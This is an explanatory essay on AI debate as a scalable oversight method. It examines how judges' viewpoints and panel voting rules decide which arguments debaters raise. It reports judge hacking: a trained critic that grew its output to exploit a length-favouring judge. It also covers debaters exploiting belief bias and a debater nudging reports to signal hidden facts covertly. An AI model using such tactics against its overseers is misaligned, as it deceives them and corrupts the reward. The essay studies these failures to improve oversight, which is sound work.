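# Judges' viewpoints in AI debate and the arguments that get raised

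## How AI debate works and where a judge's viewpoint can enter

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, reads the exchange and decides who won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and researchers have since tried it on reading comprehension, mathematics, programming and detective stories. Most of these researchers wanted to know whether judges reach the right answer.

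A judge's viewpoint, meaning the beliefs and values they held before the debate started, can sway the verdict. It might also change which arguments the debaters make. If it does, a panel of like-minded judges could miss arguments that a more mixed panel would have heard, and someone reading the transcripts afterwards could not easily tell that those arguments were missing.

### The protocol

One example is the question of whether sugar makes children hyperactive. Trials in which neither parents nor children knew whether the children had eaten sugar or a sweetener have mostly found no difference in behaviour, but many parents are sure that sugar has this effect.

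Both debaters receive the question, and one argues yes while the other argues no. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The debater arguing yes might open with birthday parties, where children eat cake and then run around screaming. Its opponent could reply that parties excite children with or without cake, and cite the trials. The first debater might object that the trials were small, and the second might answer that there were many of them. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. One side's win is the other's loss, so only the judge's vote counts for either debater.

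In the 2018 version, each debater chose its own answer, and both could choose the same one. Many later experimenters assigned the sides instead, so one debater always argued for an answer the experimenters knew to be wrong.

Irving and colleagues mainly wanted to use verdicts as a training signal. Each win earns a reward, and training makes the moves that led to rewards more likely next time. Two copies of the same model can debate each other repeatedly, much as AI systems learned Go by playing themselves. Once trained, the system can give its answer without a debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model does the grading.) The model wrote a solution, then in a second role wrote a critique of it, and a weaker model judged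 the exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Human judges would be too slow and expensive for most debates, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a separate model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge those debates instead. This model would presumably reflect the viewpoints of the people whose verdicts it was trained on.

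### Why researchers proposed it, and what they compare it with

People can train an AI system by demonstrating a task or, if they cannot do the task themselves, by rating the system's attempts. Someone who has never managed a backflip can still see whether a robot has landed one. Irving and colleagues considered tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor reliably rate, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to find. Another AI system could point out the flaw, but its objection might also be mistaken, and so might the reply to that objection. Continuing this exchange produces a debate. The scheme depends on the claim, which Irving and colleagues thought should be tested, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

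To measure what the opponent contributes, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and nobody argues back. The judge can usually ask the consultant questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used consultancy as their baseline, with the consultant arguing for the correct answer half the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) liken this setup to a worst case of ordinary human feedback, in which the rater cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They say it is probably an easy baseline to beat, since the consultant is wrong half the time by design. They also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses the answer it will defend.

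Consultancy is also the clearest case of an argument being left out. A consultant assigned to argue that sugar makes children hyperactive has no reason to mention the trials that contradict this. A judge who has never heard of those trials would have to think to ask about them.

### Three routes from viewpoint to argument

A debater may anticipate what will move a particular judge. The mathematics of debate already leaves room for this. Suppose a debate consists of one statement x and one reply y about a question q, and write H(q, x, y) = 1 when the judge sides with the first debater. Irving and colleagues express the condition for a first-debater win as

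∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, some statement x wins against every possible reply y. They used the formula to make a point about computational difficulty, with a simple algorithm as H. But H is the judge, and whether x wins depends on H, so a different x may win if the judge has other beliefs. Citing the trials may be enough for a judge who trusts trials. A parent who has lived through the parties may need to hear why parties are misleading, and that point might never come up if no judge is like that parent.

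In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving and colleagues raised a separate worry about human beliefs. People show belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. A debater could open with a falsehood the judge already believes, and the honest reply might depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues thought it likely that the best debaters would use strategies to influence this bias, for better or worse. All of this requires a debater to know something about the judge, or at least guess well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recorded its judges' prior beliefs but withheld them from the debaters, so the experiment did not test arguments fitted to an individual judge.

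Training can produce a similar result without any guessing, because it rewards whatever won before, for whatever reason. In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that their critic's output grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge model favoured length. Researchers use the term judge hacking for winning by exploiting a judge's predictable mistakes. The team then capped critiques, at 150 words in the loosest version, and accepted that the cap would also cut short some useful explanations. A preference for long answers isn't a viewpoint, but training could plausibly exploit a judge's beliefs in the same way. If the judges in training always took parents' word over trial results, a debater rewarded by their verdicts would gradually stop citing trials.

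Judges can also raise points by questioning the debaters or by talking to one another in deliberation after the debate. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes an informal trial with human experts as debaters and a layperson as judge, on a problem in theoretical computer science. The layperson misunderstood the question. The honest debater did not realise this, so never made an easy correction, and lost. In the next debate, on another problem, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout, and every judge picked the truthful side. Two informal debates are weak evidence, but they illustrate how an argument can stay unspoken because nobody knows the judge needs it. What a judge thinks to ask will depend on what that judge finds doubtful.

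It is less clear whether a judge's questions make verdicts more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that Michael and colleagues thought interactive judging helped explain why their debates worked where earlier ones had not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found no significant gain in accuracy from an AI judge's questions in preliminary runs. A question might still draw out a new argument without changing the verdict, and an accuracy score would not show this.

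Unlike questioning, deliberation happens after the debaters have finished, so neither side can answer a point that one judge raises with the others.

### Coverage, accuracy and agreement

Argument coverage is the share of the relevant arguments on a question that are actually raised. It is separate from the accuracy of the verdict, and Irving and colleagues deliberately gave up coverage to get accuracy. In their example, two debaters advise someone on where to go on holiday, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which decides the debate. Neither debater mentions Bali's beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers, or Hawaii. Irving and colleagues say explicitly that a debate does not list every relevant argument. Two strong debaters follow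 the single line of argument most likely to decide the matter, and the result on that line serves as evidence about all the others.

Low coverage is therefore a defect by the original proposal's standards only if the missing arguments would have changed the verdict. It is also a defect if people want the debate to inform them as well as produce an answer. Coverage is hard to measure because someone first has to decide which arguments are relevant.

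Agreement among judges is a third outcome, and it is a poor measure of the other two. Judges can agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes, as the strongest AI judges in *SLMJury* (2026) mostly did. Unanimity also doesn't show whether a panel heard the arguments that might have divided it.

A relevant argument can fail to affect a verdict because nobody raised it or because the judge ignored it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) labelled the causes of the 161 wrong verdicts, out of 953, that their human judges gave. In debates, most of the errors traced back to the debater with the correct answer, who had usually chosen poor quotations from the source text, so the decisive evidence never reached the judge. In other cases the judge had misread the exchange or missed key evidence in the transcript.

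These failures call for different remedies. An extra judge with a different outlook may catch a point that the others skimmed past. If the point is missing from the transcript, that judge can help only by raising it themselves, or if their presence changes what the debaters choose to say.

### From one judge to several

When Irving and colleagues proposed debate, they listed a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as a possible remedy for belief bias, along with giving better judges more weight and training people to judge.

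In 2019, Irving and Askell asked social scientists whether teams would be better judges if individuals are not good enough. They called majority voting the simplest option and suggested that several people discussing an answer might do better. They also pointed to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 65% of the time, and adding more judges raises that figure. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right about 35% of the time. The theorem takes the judges' accuracy as given and does not account for the possibility that a different set of judges would have heard different arguments.

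The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has since listed these ideas for testing in its *Cognitive Science* agenda, which credits Irving and Askell. The agenda starts from the ways human raters can introduce systematic error into training, such as idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention and moral blind spots. AISI wants to test whether it helps to weight ratings by the raters' confidence, pool several people's ratings, let raters discuss their preferences before they rate, or let them query the model. It would judge each method by whether the trained model produces better outputs, assuming that their quality is knowable at least in theory. The agenda is about the quality of judgment and leaves open whether pooling or discussion would widen the range of arguments.

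### How well debate works as of 2026

Debate usually produces more accurate judgments than consultancy, but it less reliably improves on a judge answering alone. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on all their tasks, but its results against a judge answering alone were mixed wherever the judge could see the same material as the debaters. Carro and colleagues report that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while weaker AI judges showed no consistent gain. Style remains a problem. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 369 human judges, found that manipulative rhetoric shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, whichever side used it.

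Elasky and colleagues offer a partial explanation for debate's uneven record. They paired stronger debaters with weaker AI judges on coding and logic problems, using a version of debate in which a critic may agree or disagree with a proposed answer. Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judges tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are not many. But a wider range of arguments probably would not have helped in the two failures, because the judges were often not testing the objections they already had.

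## The case that a well-designed debate does not need diverse judges

Two Go professionals can settle which of them is stronger by playing a game in front of almost any amateur, who only has to check that they follow the rules and count the score. If AI debate worked like this, a like-minded panel of judges would reach the same verdicts as a diverse one.

There are two main ways to argue that debate can come close to this. One is to rely on competition between the debaters to bring out every argument that matters. The other is to accept that judges will make mistakes and design the protocol so that a winning claim has to withstand them.

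### Competition between the debaters

According to the competition argument, a judge does not need to know which points to ask about, because one of the debaters will always want to raise them. In the sugar debate, the debater arguing "no" benefits from citing the trials, and the debater arguing "yes" benefits from exposing any weakness in them. A fact that helps neither side presumably has little bearing on the question.

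Debaters can also raise false arguments, so this case depends on Irving and colleagues' 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They illustrate it with a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat and the judge does not. Each debater may reveal a single pixel. The honest debater says that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar, who claims the animal is a dog, cannot admit that an eye is there, so it says the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that there should then be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle too. Each lie has to fit the facts around it, and eventually the two disagree about one pixel, which the honest debater reveals. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult once the players knew how to play.

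The same narrowing works in mathematics. Suppose a debater gives the wrong number of primes below a million. Its count must then be wrong for the lower or upper half of the range. The opponent picks the half with the mistake, the debater has to split that half in turn, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge can check that, and judges who disagree about sugar will still agree that 91 is not prime because it is 7 times 13.

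The 2018 paper also includes a small experiment in which the judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters argued for different digits and took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The judge had not changed, so the improvement came from better evidence. It was still particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink. An honest debater could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. Changing the rules, rather than the judge, would have allowed that argument.

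The competition argument also requires that the honest debater can find the refutation. In the 2018 analysis, this could take a number of computing steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the number of steps the honest debater needs grows far more slowly, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. This makes the argument more realistic for demanding questions.

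### The economics of interested parties

Economists had studied a similar idea decades earlier. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that a decision-maker will learn everything relevant if interested parties compete to influence the decision. They assumed that the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold a fact but cannot misstate it undetected.

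They found that the conventional wisdom holds only under certain conditions. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker reasons strategically and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want. A buyer who knows that car sellers like to show good service records will suspect the worst of a seller who shows none, so a seller with a decent record will produce it. An unsophisticated or poorly informed buyer may not suspect a missing record, and competition is not generally enough for such people. But competition can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge and strategic reasoning if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings, good decisions require both competition and a sceptical decision-maker.

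AI debate looks like a favourable case because the two debaters' interests are directly opposed. It fits the assumption about verifiable information less well, because a judge can check a quotation against a text but usually cannot check a debater's summary of a dozen trials without reading them. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) offers some reassurance. It studies speakers who send messages in turn and have a limited ability to prove their claims. A decision-maker who knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict can still draw full and correct conclusions, and needs surprisingly little proof to do so.

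The word limit on statements is another complication, because each point a debater makes leaves less room for others. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, one party may reveal less because another is revealing more, so adding a party can leave the decision-maker worse off. A word limit only loosely resembles the costs in their model, but the result is a reason to doubt that adding debaters always adds arguments.

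### Arguments the judge would dismiss

The more serious problem is that competition gives debaters a reason to raise an argument only if it would move the judge. Suppose parents who expect sugar to make their children wild are more likely to see wildness in ordinary play. This would help the debater arguing that sugar has no such effect. A judge without children might find the point decisive, but one who trusts what they saw at their own child's parties might dismiss it or take offence. A debater that expects the second reaction will use its few statements on something else, and its opponent won't raise the point either.

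Debaters with opposed interests can make up for a judge's ignorance of the facts, but it is much less clear that they can help when the judge hears a fact and gives it no weight.

Someone who favours the competition argument could reply that the debater can argue for the point instead of just asserting it. It could start from premises the judge accepts, perhaps other cases in which people saw what they expected to see. Irving and colleagues infer from their mathematical results that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do in practice. They leave open whether humans are above that threshold. I expect the answer to vary with the subject, since people who reason well about most things can be stubborn about a few.

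When debaters leave out arguments that a judge would dismiss, it does not always harm the judge. In *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) model firms and political campaigners that learn about their audience's preferences and choose what to disclose accordingly. This can benefit both them and their audience, depending partly on how strongly the firms or campaigners compete and whether the audience is wary of them.

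### A model of when truth-telling wins

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a model of debate simple enough to prove when competition favors true answers. The model world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and each question is about a quantity that depends on those features. Two debaters each give an answer, then take turns revealing N features each. They have no reason to misstate a feature, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge starts with accurate probabilities, updates them correctly on each revealed feature, and ends with an estimate of the quantity. A debater's score depends on how much closer its answer is to that estimate than its opponent's.

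If the true answer depends on N features or fewer, the debate reaches it, because either debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant feature alone. With even one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a lift is safe only if ten parts are all sound, and a judge initially gives each part a 50% chance of being sound. In fact, all ten are sound. An honest debater with seven turns can reveal seven of them, which leaves the judge only 12.5% confident that the lift is safe (½ × ½ × ½). The opponent can keep the judge's confidence there by avoiding the other three parts.

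A debater can also stall. It might reveal that the lift's cable came from a faulty batch, which forces the honest debater to use a turn revealing that the owner has since replaced it. On some questions, one objection takes several turns to answer, and on others the judge sides with whichever debater spoke last. Kovařík and Carey suggest a check that does not require a different judge. If reversing the order of the debaters makes a large difference to their scores, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

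Missing arguments often matter less if each argument is an independent piece of evidence. The judge's confidence then follows a simple sum, measured in log-odds (a scale on which 0 means fifty-fifty and positive numbers favour yes):

final confidence = starting confidence + N strongest arguments for yes − N strongest arguments for no

The error in the judge's final confidence is the difference between the amounts of evidence the two sides left unsaid. If those amounts are equal, the judge ends up with the same confidence as after hearing every argument. But suppose yes has six arguments, with strengths 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, while no has two, with strengths 3 and 2. The judge starts at 0, and each debater has two turns. The judge hears 4 for yes and 5 for no, and ends at −1, or about 27% confidence in yes. Hearing all eight arguments would have put the judge at +3, or about 95%.

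Real evidence also overlaps, so ten trials with the same flaw may be worth little more than one. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that debate can handle several lines of evidence if they combine in a simple way, such as addition, but that it is unclear what happens otherwise. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which criticises plans to hand AI safety research over to AI agents, warns that debate may not work on tasks without clear criteria for success, because existing protocols have no good way to aggregate correlated evidence.

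The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model has no mistaken beliefs. They left biased judges to future work, but noted that the failures they found in worst-case worlds might become the norm with a biased judge. The sum they use for independent evidence suggests how bias could affect the choice of arguments. If a judge starts out leaning towards the wrong answer, the verdict may change, but each debater's strongest arguments stay the same. If the judge misjudges how strong particular arguments are, the debaters will rank them differently, and neither will use an argument the judge gives no weight while it has a better one.

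A judge who is sure that sugar causes hyperactivity can therefore still hear about the trials, as long as they accept trials as evidence. Which arguments get raised may depend more on what kinds of evidence the judge accepts than on what they believe about the answer.

Even a guarantee of correct verdicts would not determine which arguments debaters make. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that a debater can often win in several ways and can choose among them for some other purpose, deciding which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In the mathematical model of debate they analysed, one debater reports a series of probabilities and the other may challenge any of them. The rules have to tolerate small errors, so a debater can nudge its reports up or down to signal a hidden fact without losing. Each report reveals very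 little, but the total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small errors that persist over several rounds, which limits this strategy but gives the judge more work. Their model does not cover judges' viewpoints, but it shows that a proof about verdicts need not constrain the rest of the transcript.

### A protocol that tolerates the judge's mistakes

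The alternative to relying on competition is to plan for judges sometimes being wrong. Irving, by then at AISI, took this approach in 2025, just after he and his colleagues published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). The paper outlines how an AI company might argue that a research agent trained through debate is safe to use. One step in the argument is that an agent that does well at debate must be mostly honest, and judge hacking would undermine this step.

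Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a follow-up post, treats debate as a shortcut through a much larger procedure, a huge tree of sub-questions in which a person answers the ones at the tips. Covering the whole tree would take far too much work, so the debaters choose which branch to follow. Asking more often can compensate for the person's random errors, but systematic errors produce the same wrong answer each time. The procedure then has to find different questions that avoid the mistake, which Irving considers a demanding requirement.

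He therefore makes the weaker assumption that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater defends a claim and the other, the critic, attacks it. The critic marks up to a fraction ε of the questions and may replace the judge's answer to any of them with any other answer. The defender wins only if the claim still holds with those replacements.

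This works because the critic could have marked exactly the questions that the judge gets wrong. A claim that survives the most damaging set the critic can find should also survive the judge's real mistakes. With unlimited computing power on both sides, the defender can win if and only if some argument for the claim is robust to errors on a fraction ε of questions. Irving suspects that something useful also holds for realistic debaters, but he is not confident.

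If the defender claims that sugar has no effect and rests its whole case on the judge's opinion of one trial, the critic can win by overwriting that opinion. A defender with five good trials, any one of which would be enough, is in a much stronger position. Debaters trained this way would presumably learn to offer several independent lines of support, so the protocol might increase argument coverage as a side effect.

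It would also make the panel's composition less important. A blind spot that all the judges share counts like any other error, as long as it fits within ε, so nobody has to assemble judges with different views to find it.

This is harder to put into practice, because the critic's full list of marked questions would be far too long to write out. Irving suggests freezing a copy of the critic at the start and asking it about one question at a time, with no memory of the earlier ones. The organisers would test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it does not mark too many. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, which Irving says could be very hard.

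### Which questions the fraction refers to

Irving himself points out a larger difficulty, which is that the assumption about ε means little until someone specifies the set of questions it applies to. That set could be the questions people ordinarily answer or the questions that trained debaters end up putting to the judge, and the two may be very different.

Suppose judges get 1,000 of 100,000 ordinary questions wrong, an error rate of 1%. A debate uses their answers to only 200 of these questions, and the debaters have steered it so that 150 of the 200 are among the 1,000 that judges get wrong. Then 75% of the answers used in the debate are wrong, even though the judges' error rate on ordinary questions is still 1%.

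Giving the critic an allowance of 1% does not easily solve this. If the allowance applies to the 100,000 ordinary questions, the critic can mark 1,000 of them, which is enough to cover all 200 used in the debate if it can predict them. The defender would then lose even with a true claim, unless it could find support in other questions. If the allowance applies to the 200 questions in the debate, the critic can mark only two, although the judges are wrong on 150.

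Designers can at least learn which questions the debaters ask by observing them after training, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. In both cases, as Irving says, the claim that judges are wrong on no more than ε remains an assumption.

Errors that stem from a shared viewpoint seem especially likely to cluster in this way. A panel of parents could have a tiny overall error rate and still be wrong about most questions to do with sugar. In a debate about sugar, those are mostly the questions they would have to judge. Irving gives a more consequential example in an online comment. Many organisations plan to use debate or similar methods to oversee AI systems that do safety research, and people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

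### Objections to the proposal

In the comments on Irving's post, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked what sort of claim could be defended against such a critic. In his pessimistic analogy, the human judge is replaced by a device that correctly reports whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The device's answers about related programs might help the defender, but those programs are a tiny fraction of all programs, so the critic can overwrite every relevant answer. The defender can then win only by proving its claim without the device. Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was. It also assumes that the critic marks its questions after learning what the debate is about, which is the order in Irving's version with the frozen copy.

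Dai also asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment, since many of the questions put to judges have no known right answer. Irving replied that using more resources, such as teams with more expertise and time, can sometimes produce more accurate answers. Comparing these with the judges' answers would give some indication of ε if the designers know which distribution of questions to sample, which he acknowledged is hard. He also suggested raising ε until the system starts to struggle with its work, then lowering it a little. He conceded that this "isn't amazing", but expected that designers would have to set a number of safety parameters this way. An ε chosen this way depends on how strict the protocol can be before it stops being useful, and the judges' actual error rate might still be higher.

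A better-resourced team estimating ε could spend longer on each question and still repeat the judges' mistakes if it shared their viewpoint, which would make the estimate too low. The organisers would probably need to include some people on the team who do not share that viewpoint, even if the debates themselves used a like-minded panel.

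## The case that judges' viewpoints decide which arguments are made

Debaters usually have little room to make their case. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, each had three turns of at most 100 words. A debater rewarded for winning will presumably use those words on whatever persuades the judges whose votes it needs. If those judges all think alike, including a point that would matter only to someone else won't help the debater win, even if the point is true.

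Judges' viewpoints can decide which arguments are made even if the debaters are honest and the judges are sensible. This only requires that arguments persuade some people more than others and that the debaters have some idea of who is judging. How much the panel's make-up matters depends on how the organisers combine the judges' opinions into one verdict.

### Six arguments and four slots

Suppose the debater arguing that sugar does not make children hyperactive has six good points but can make only four. Points a1, a2 and a3 appeal to judges who trust trials (type A), and a1 might be the trial results themselves. Points b1, b2 and b3 appeal to judges who trust what they have seen at home (type B), and b1 might be that parties excite children whether or not there is cake. Judges add up the weights of the points they hear and side with the debater if the total reaches 6.

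| | a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for a type A judge | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight for a type B judge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

With three type A judges, a1 and a2 are enough because they add up to 7. The debater could put b1 in a spare slot, but it would gain nothing and would more likely use the slot to answer its opponent.

If a type B judge replaces one of the three and the panel keeps majority voting, the same two points still win, by two votes to one. The panel is now diverse, but the debater has no more reason than before to mention parties. An organiser who added the type B judge to broaden the debate would probably get the same transcript.

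Under a unanimity rule, the debater has to reach a total of 6 with each type of judge. It can use a1, a2, b1 and b2, which gives every judge a total of 7. It could use a3 instead of a2, or b3 instead of b2, but it always needs two points of each kind. Argument coverage on this side of the debate rises from two of the six points to four.

The organisers could also drop the threshold and reward the debater for how far it moves the panel on average. If the panel has two type A judges and one type B judge, a1, a2 and a3 each count twice. They are then worth 8, 6 and 4 across the panel, while b1, b2 and b3 are worth 4, 3 and 2. The best four arguments are a1, a2, a3 and b1, which total 22, or about 7.3 per judge. The type B judge now hears one argument that moves them, but remains unconvinced at 4.

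Finally, suppose the organisers draw one of the three judges at random to decide the debate. A debater that doesn't know which judge will be drawn wins two times out of three if it argues only a1 and a2, and every time if it also argues b1 and b2. If it learns in advance that the judge is type A, it again doesn't need b1 and b2.

Rewarding a debater in proportion to its share of the votes has the same effect as a random draw. On the mixed panel, the debater would get two-thirds of the full reward for making a1 and a2, and all of it for adding b1 and b2, so it has a reason to address the minority.

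In this example, adding a judge with another viewpoint has no effect under majority voting. Organisers who want a minority's arguments in the transcript also have to give debaters a reason to win that minority's votes.

### Larger panels, shorter debates and an opponent

Choosing judges at random, as Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018, should make debaters unsure whom they need to persuade, but this uncertainty shrinks as the panel grows. Suppose two-thirds of a large pool of judges are type A. Each pair of judges added to the panel then makes it safer for a debater to leave out the b points. A debater that uses only a points wins 67% of the time before one randomly chosen judge, 74% before a panel of three deciding by majority vote, and 86% before a panel of nine.

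A tighter word limit can have the same result. With three slots instead of four, the debater cannot persuade both types, so it cannot win under unanimity. Before a single randomly chosen judge, its best choice is to aim at type A and accept losing a third of the time. It then drops the b points, although the judges are as diverse as before.

If a unanimity rule requires one debater to win every judge's vote, its opponent needs only one vote and can aim everything it says at whichever judge is easiest to keep doubtful. The rule might widen the range of arguments the first debater makes and narrow the opponent's. The organisers could require both sides to win unanimously, but some debates would then end without a winner.

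Requiring judges to reach a consensus differs from requiring unanimity among judges who vote independently. Carro and colleagues had some panels of AI judges discuss the debate until they agreed, and judges in the minority often gave in. A debater that expects this needs to persuade only the majority. Weighting votes by confidence can instead favor the minority. If two type A judges each report a confidence of 40 and one type B judge reports 90, the type B judge outvotes them, so the debater should appeal to whichever judge is likely to be most confident.

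The example also exaggerates the difference between the judges. Someone who trusts trials might still find the point about parties fairly persuasive. If type A judges gave b1 a weight of 5, a debater would want to use it in front of any of these panels. On many factual questions, judges with different viewpoints may rank the arguments similarly.

### Points that judges raise themselves

Judges who can question the debaters can ask about what matters to them instead of waiting for someone to guess it. If nobody has said whether the trials included children whose parents consider them sensitive to sugar, for example, a judge might ask.

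Suppose each of three judges has a 30% chance of noticing this gap. If they notice things independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one notices it is about 66%. If all three always notice the same things, that chance is 30%. If two always notice the same things and the third is independent, it is 51%.

Panels of AI models probably fall somewhere in between. A reader of the post *When does debate help a weak judge* pointed out that every pairing in its experiments used models from the same family, so the critic might miss the same errors as the judge. The experimenters replied that they thought this was likely and would test it with models from different families.

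Judges can be independent and still share a viewpoint. Three parents could judge independently and each have only a 5% chance of asking how the researchers measured hyperactivity. The chance that at least one of them asks is then 14%. Replacing one parent with a researcher who has a 50% chance of asking raises it to 55%, which would otherwise take sixteen parents. When a point comes naturally only to people with a certain background, one such person can be more likely to raise it than a much larger panel without them.

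This helps only if judges can speak during the debate. Carro and colleagues showed their judges finished transcripts, so no judge could have changed what the debaters wrote. It also matters whether people ask good questions. AISI's list of open problems includes which queries to a stronger AI model work best and whether people tend to ask the most informative ones.

### Advisers who disagree with the decision-maker

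So far the debater has chosen from a fixed set of arguments. A debater that can look things up also has to decide how hard to search, and economic theory suggests that disagreement affects this decision too.

Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, analysed a decision-maker who relies on an adviser. Both want the decision to fit the facts, but they start with different beliefs about them and know that they disagree. The adviser can put effort into looking for evidence but may find nothing. He can show or withhold any evidence he finds, but he cannot falsify it.

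Suppose a town is ordering food for a festival. The organiser expects 500 people, and her adviser expects 600. The adviser might find a survey of residents, and he and the organiser would then each settle halfway between the survey's figure and their own starting guess.

If the survey estimate is 600, the organiser would move to 550. The adviser thinks this is an improvement, so he shows her the result. If the estimate is 480, she would move to 490, while he would lower his own estimate only to 540. He would rather she stayed at 500, so he says nothing. As long as she infers nothing from his silence, he hides any result between 300 and 500. He would show her anything lower, because it would convince even him that 500 is far too high. An adviser who had expected 500 people from the start would have no reason to hide any result.

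For this reason, the like-minded adviser would be better if the amount of evidence were fixed and the evidence inconclusive. But the adviser who expects 600 people has more reason to look for a survey, because he believes it will probably show about 600 and bring the organiser closer to what he thinks is the truth. Che and Kartik call this the persuasion motive. An adviser who already agrees with the organiser does not expect evidence to move her in any particular direction.

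If the organiser is shrewd, the adviser has a second reason to search for a survey. If he brings her none, she will suspect that he found a low figure and hid it, so she will order for fewer than 500 people.

Greater disagreement therefore makes advisers gather more evidence but also withhold more of what they find. Che and Kartik conclude that the best adviser disagrees with the decision-maker at least a little, because when the disagreement is very small, the benefit of the adviser's extra effort outweighs the little he hides. They assume that an adviser who disagrees is no better at finding evidence than a like-minded one, so this benefit comes only from incentives.

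They also find that letting the adviser make the decision can reduce his effort, since he no longer has anyone to persuade. A judge who accepts whatever a debater says could have a similar effect, because a debater that can win by assertion alone has little reason to look up the trials.

The comparison with AI debate is loose, because a debater is rewarded for winning, whether or not the judge ends up right. The debater is closer to an adviser whom the caterer pays to argue for a high attendance estimate. Che and Kartik also analysed such advisers. If the adviser shares the organiser's beliefs about attendance, he has no reason to expect a survey to help his cause, so the persuasion motive disappears. A slight difference in goals, unlike a slight difference in beliefs, need not benefit the decision-maker.

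Debate has an advantage over a single adviser because the opponent can bring up whatever the first debater withholds. It might therefore keep much of the extra effort that disagreement produces while losing less information to withholding. This is a conjecture, since the model has only one adviser. The model also has only one decision-maker, so it doesn't cover panels. A diverse panel makes it more likely that each debater faces someone who still needs evidence, but under majority voting the debater may be able to win without that person's vote.

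### Judge hacking and the case for juries

Judges can differ in their mistakes as well as in which sound arguments they value. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) warn in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They argue on theoretical grounds that a jury of several judges could reduce this risk, provided the judges do not all share the same bias. If they do, a majority vote preserves the error, however large the jury.

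A jury could be harder to fool than a single judge if its members have different blind spots. Suppose a debater can choose among 1,000 false claims, and a judge would wrongly accept 100 of them. Three judges with identical blind spots, deciding by majority, would accept the same 100. If each judge instead accepted a random 10% of the claims, independently of the others, a majority would accept only 28 on average (1,000 × (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1)). If no two judges' blind spots overlapped, no false claim would win a majority.

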